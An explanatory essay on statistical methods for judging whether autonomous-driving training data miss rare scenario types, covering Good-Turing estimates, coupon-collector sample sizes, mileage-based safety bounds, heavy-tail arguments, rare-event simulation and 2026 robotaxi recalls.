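### How driving breaks the assumptions

Good-Turing assumes that the clips are drawn independently, come from one unchanging distribution, and are all labeled correctly. Driving data usually violate all three assumptions.

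If a wall collapses onto a road and the fleet passes it 40 times that week, the category "collapsed wall" has 40 clips of one event. When cars record most events several times, few categories have only one clip, and the estimate is much too low. Developers can correct the estimate by counting each event once, but they then have to recognise that clips from different cars and days show the same wall.

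Some events affect the whole fleet at once. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman on a power cut that switches off every traffic light. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars cope, the other 20 are in trouble at the same time. Cars with the same software lose the independence of human drivers, who would react in many different ways.

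The distribution also changes. Roads have different hazards in winter, new kinds of vehicle appear, and companies expand to new cities. An estimate from 10,000 clips of Phoenix in summer applies only to new clips from the same city and season. Many datasets do not even represent the roads where the fleet drives, because the cars upload only clips that a trigger selected.

Wrong labels can make the estimate too high or too low. If annotators mislabel one clip in 200 and each mistake creates a new category, the 10,000 clips will contain 50 false singletons, as many as in the whole example above. Software that can only choose from a fixed list will label an unknown vehicle "lorry" and remove a true singleton, so the estimate could be zero even in a city full of unfamiliar vehicles.

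### Scenario types as collectable coupons

Another approach is to calculate how much data would make it unlikely that anything is missing. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as a coupon-collector problem, like working out how many football stickers a child has to buy to complete an album.

The estimate starts with the known scenario types and their frequencies in recorded drives. It then adds one imaginary type with a small probability p_new and scales the other probabilities down so that the total stays 1. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared, and repeats this many times. The required sample size S is the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the repetitions.

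| Known types | Probability of the rarest | S if p_new is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.5% | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 45 | 0.3% | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 6 | 0.19% | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| 30 | 0.01% | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, only its own probability matters. The chance of missing it in S draws is (1 − p_new)^S, which falls to 5% when S is about 3/p_new. Most of the table follows from this formula without any simulation. By the same formula, the two highest figures in the last column should also be just under 300,000, and Hauer and colleagues don't explain why theirs are 11% higher.

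In Hauer and colleagues' worked example, a developer has 50,000 samples of 45 types. To be 99% sure of having seen any type with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs 46,561 samples and can stop. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, the developer needs 512,982 and has to continue. Nobody knows which value of this probability, p_new, is appropriate, and Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to choose in advance. They also invented three of their four distributions. They warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

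*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes with up to nine vehicles into 64, 128 or 253 categories. With p_new at 1 in 1,000, completeness required 3,853, 29,986 and 35,773 scenes respectively. The training set had 9,841 scenes, so it was complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128 or 253.

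Roßberg and colleagues see a contradiction here, because Hauer and colleagues had concluded that the number of categories hardly matters. But the last row of the table above shows a similar jump for a list whose rarest types are very rare. In a set of 9,841 scenes, a category with a single scene has a frequency of about 1 in 10,000, and the formula gives about 29,500 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The published numbers are roughly what we would expect if the list of 128 contained one such category and the list of 253 contained two. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass would then be only 0.01 to 0.02%.

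Neither calculation describes real motorways very well. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, unlike on the road. Their network also pulls neglected categories towards existing scenes until nearly all the categories are in use, so the number of singletons depends partly on how the network learns.

A developer could avoid much of this by freezing the list and then collecting new clips. If none of 30,000 independent new clips falls outside the list, the missing mass (the total probability of everything not on the list) is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The developer doesn't have to guess a value for p_new, but still needs someone who can tell when a clip fits no category.

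### Miles without a death

The same factor of three appears in the best-known calculation about testing driverless cars. If a car causes no deaths in n miles, its true death rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of n miles without a death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) sets this limit equal to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and gets 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles an hour.

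A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to 578 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles are enough to compare their rates.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of 5 to 30 billion miles by RAND (which published *Driving to Safety*), Mobileye and Volvo because they use a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. The criticism does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from an exact formula for a test without failures.

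The mileage is less of an obstacle than it was in 2016. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* describes a fleet 40 times as large as the one in the calculation. Under the same assumptions, that fleet would cover 275 million miles in under four months and 8.8 billion in ten years. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate. The earlier miles were also driven with older software, so they count in full only if every update was at least as safe as the version before it.

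Because mileage bounds count deaths regardless of cause, they don't require a list of situations, but they also don't show which situations are missing from the training data.

### When fixing surprises barely helps

Developers count failures and also fix them. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses two imaginary worlds to show that fixing them may achieve very little. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developers test for a billion miles and fix everything they find.

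| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between two surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly 0 | About 990 |
| Result of fixing everything found | Probably no surprises left | One every 1.01 million miles |

In the first world, each kind turns up about ten times, so the developers find them all. In the second, they find only about 1% of the kinds, and the car is hardly any safer after a thousand repairs. The second world has a heavy tail, meaning that each kind of event is extremely rare, but there are so many kinds that together they account for most of the risk.

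The third row is not in Koopman's slides, but it follows from his numbers. Good-Turing, applied to the 1,000 surprises, gives a chance of nearly 0% that the next surprise will be of a new kind in the first world, and 99% in the second. A company that records its surprises could therefore check which world its record resembles more. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, so in 2018 he was presenting the heavy tail as a possibility.

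Real roads probably produce a mixture of common and rare surprises. If half of the surprises came from 50 common kinds and half from 50,000 rare ones, a billion miles of testing and fixing would double the distance between surprises to about two million miles. The next billion would add only about 1%. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that driving, failing and fixing may never make cars safe enough, and that a car also needs to detect when it encounters a surprise.

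The result depends heavily on the assumption that each repair removes exactly one kind of surprise. If each repair removed 50 related kinds without overlap, the thousand repairs would remove about half of all kinds, and the distance between surprises would double in the second world too. A learned system might well generalise this way, since examples of one flooded road should help with others.

It might even fail to learn the case it was retrained on. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a March 2026 press report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that bad habits are hard to train out of end-to-end networks. Waymo says it does not use a pure end-to-end network, so its trouble with school buses is weak evidence for this explanation.

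Koopman also gives a reason to expect very many kinds of situation. If a person rests a hand on a stop sign's pole, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign. The two scenes require different driving, even though both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, which are all common in any large dataset.

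### Making rare events common in simulation

Rare events also slow down learning. Liu and Feng (2022) describe the problem mathematically in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. In training, software calculates from each scene how the network's weights should change, then averages these changes over many scenes. Liu and Feng assume that ordinary scenes teach the network nothing about safety and only add noise to the average, and that the noise is equally strong in all scenes. If one scene in a million is critical, setting the contributions of ordinary scenes to zero would then reduce the variance of the average by a factor of a million. Without this step, training would need a million times as many scenes to reach the same precision.

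Liu and Feng note that the assumption about equal noise is most plausible early in training. Later, a network that already handles ordinary scenes well should get only small corrections from them. Selecting the critical scenes is also harder than collecting crashes. Liu and Feng point out that the selection should include near misses, because the network also has to learn from successful escapes.

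Importance sampling is one of two established ways to produce rare events faster in simulation. Engineers make the event more common, then correct for the change when they estimate its real rate. Suppose a car ahead brakes hard in one of 10,000 real drives, but in half of the simulated ones. Each resulting crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. If 100 of 1,000 simulated drives end in such a crash, the estimated real rate is one in 50,000 drives. Without the change, it would take about five million simulated drives to see 100 crashes.

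Importance splitting divides the path to a crash into stages. If one drive in 100 gets too close to the car ahead, one in 100 of those gets much too close, and one in 100 of those crashes, the overall probability is one in a million. The software copies the drives that reach each stage and continues the copies from there, so it only has to measure three probabilities of 1%, which is easy.

Liu and Feng report that most driving tests based on importance sampling work only for simple scenarios, because the error can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable multiplies the variance by 1.5, 20 variables multiply it by more than 3,000. They proposed concentrating on the critical moments. In 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues reported that simulated traffic trained in this way made crash-rate tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

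Importance sampling in simulation is a strong reply to the problem of rarity, but it does not solve the problem of unknown categories. It can turn a probability of one in a million into one in two, but it cannot raise a probability of zero. If the simulator has no floods, no number of simulated miles will include one. Waymo considers it impossible to find every edge case on the road and uses simulation to discover some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them. This can work for new combinations of things the simulator already contains. For anything else, the objection in Koopman's 2018 slides that simulation "only tests things you have thought of" still applies.

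### Counting with uncertainty flags

Sorting 10,000 clips by hand is slow, so a developer might have people review only the high-uncertainty clips and count the new categories there. Suppose the planner's uncertainty flags 30 of the 50 singletons in the example. The developer would then estimate the missing mass at 30/10,000, or 0.3%, while the full count gives 0.5%.

The 0.3% is a reasonable estimate of how often the car will meet something both new and flagged. The other 0.2% consists of new situations in which the network is confident, for example because it discards the unusual detail or because all the networks in an ensemble learned the same shortcut. Nobody counts these situations, and an uncertainty alarm would not slow the car down in them.

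Flags can also cause the opposite error. Tractors may appear in a hundred unflagged clips and only one flagged clip, which was flagged because the sun was low. Someone who sees only the flagged clips would count tractors as a singleton.

To correct for both, people also have to review a random sample of the unflagged clips. If they check 3,000 and find nothing new, the share of new situations among the unflagged clips is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Even a share below 0.1% may be a lot, since the unusual miles Waymo's reviewers accepted were only 0.03% of its logs.

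Another idea is to compare two detectors, as biologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If the first detector finds A unusual situations, the second finds B, and M are on both lists, the estimated total is

A × B / M

Suppose an ensemble finds 60 situations, a detector based on image features finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100. The two detectors together found 80, so 20 seem to be missing.

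This assumes that the second detector is equally likely to find a situation whether or not the first one found it. If there were really 200 situations, and neither detector could notice 100 of them because both use the same pretrained image network, the counts would still be 60, 50 and 30, and the formula would still give 20 missing situations instead of 120. The overlap contains no information about situations that neither detector can notice.

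The second list is therefore more useful if it comes from a source with different weaknesses, such as drivers' takeovers, crash reports, or complaints from police and firefighters. A firefighter's complaint about a robotaxi blocking the way, for example, doesn't depend on whether the car was uncertain.

### What robotaxis met in 2026

The most informative outside list of 2026 came from the US road safety regulator, in a letter to developers dated 8 July (NHTSA, 2026). It described a pattern of driverless cars interfering with the police and other emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA named no company. It wrote that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency", which in ISO 21448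 means a weakness of the design rather than a broken part.

NHTSA asked developers to work on this immediately and said it would meet with them by the end of the month. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the NHTSA press release that accompanied the letter, says the agency has also started developing performance standards for automated vehicles.

Several recalls that year concerned similar situations. A recall for a software problem usually means an update rather than a visit to a workshop. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, Amazon's Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles in July because they failed to identify smoke, after one had driven into an active emergency. A few months earlier, Waymo had recalled cars after several drove into flooded streets. Another Waymo recall concerned closed roads and construction zones. According to TTNews (2026),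 some of Waymo's cars had driven through roadworks without slowing down enough, and the company responded by recalling thousands of cars and pausing its freeway service.

Floods, roadworks and smoke are foreseeable events that almost any developer would list, and construction is one of the categories in Waymo's own WOD-E2E dataset. With categories that coarse, the missing mass could be close to zero, yet the cars still failed. The training data may have lacked finer categories, such as smoke drifting across a road without cones, or it may have contained plenty of examples that the networks did not learn from. Neither the letter nor the press reports describe what was in the training data or whether the cars' uncertainty rose, so these cases don't show whether an uncertainty signal would have helped.

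NHTSA's sentence about edge cases is about how often emergencies happen on the road. They could be common there and still rare in the training data. Koopman defines an edge case as something underrepresented in training, and argues that any mistake without an equipment fault shows that the car has met one. If so, a car with working equipment could never fail in a well-represented situation. VAD often failed on nuScenes although most of the test scenes resembled its training data, so the definition is too broad for deciding which recordings to collect.

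The fleet's growth explains part of the increase in incidents. Entrepreneur reports that Waymo's fleet has quintupled to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas. If each car drives 1,000 miles a week and meets one surprise per million miles, a fleet of 800 averages fewer than one surprise a week and a fleet of 4,000 averages four, although no single car has become more dangerous. New cities can also raise the rate per mile, because they have situations the old cities did not.

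After a fireworks show in San Francisco on 4 July, Waymo's cars blocked intersections and at least two drove over exploding fireworks, according to Entrepreneur, which cites the New York Times. Exploding fireworks on the road may well be new to a network, but it was predictable when they were most likely. An estimate based on independent draws cannot use that information, and it would also treat the many cars stuck in the same crowd as separate events.

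### Fewer crashes, and what they leave out

Waymo's cars nevertheless crash much less often than human drivers. According to Engadget, a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found that Waymo's cars had roughly 65% fewer crashes in 2025. An opinion piece on Streetsblog gives the institute's figure as 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. Waymo claims 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries. By contrast, Engadget also reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin.

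Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of this size. Kalra and Paddock give a human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a reduction of 65% would mean about 67 crashes over that distance. But many of the problems in NHTSA's letter would not appear in these statistics. Crash counts leave out cars that block emergency services or pass school buses, as noted in the Streetsblog piece.

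An average can also hide poor driving in rare situations. Here is an invented example in which human drivers and robotaxis cover the same distance on the same roads:

| Crashes | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary situations | 95 | 15 |
| In unusual situations | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 35 |

The robotaxis could have 65% fewer crashes overall but four times as many in unusual situations. To find out whether this is happening, the insurers would have to sort both sets of crashes by situation, and the rarest situations would have too few crashes to compare.
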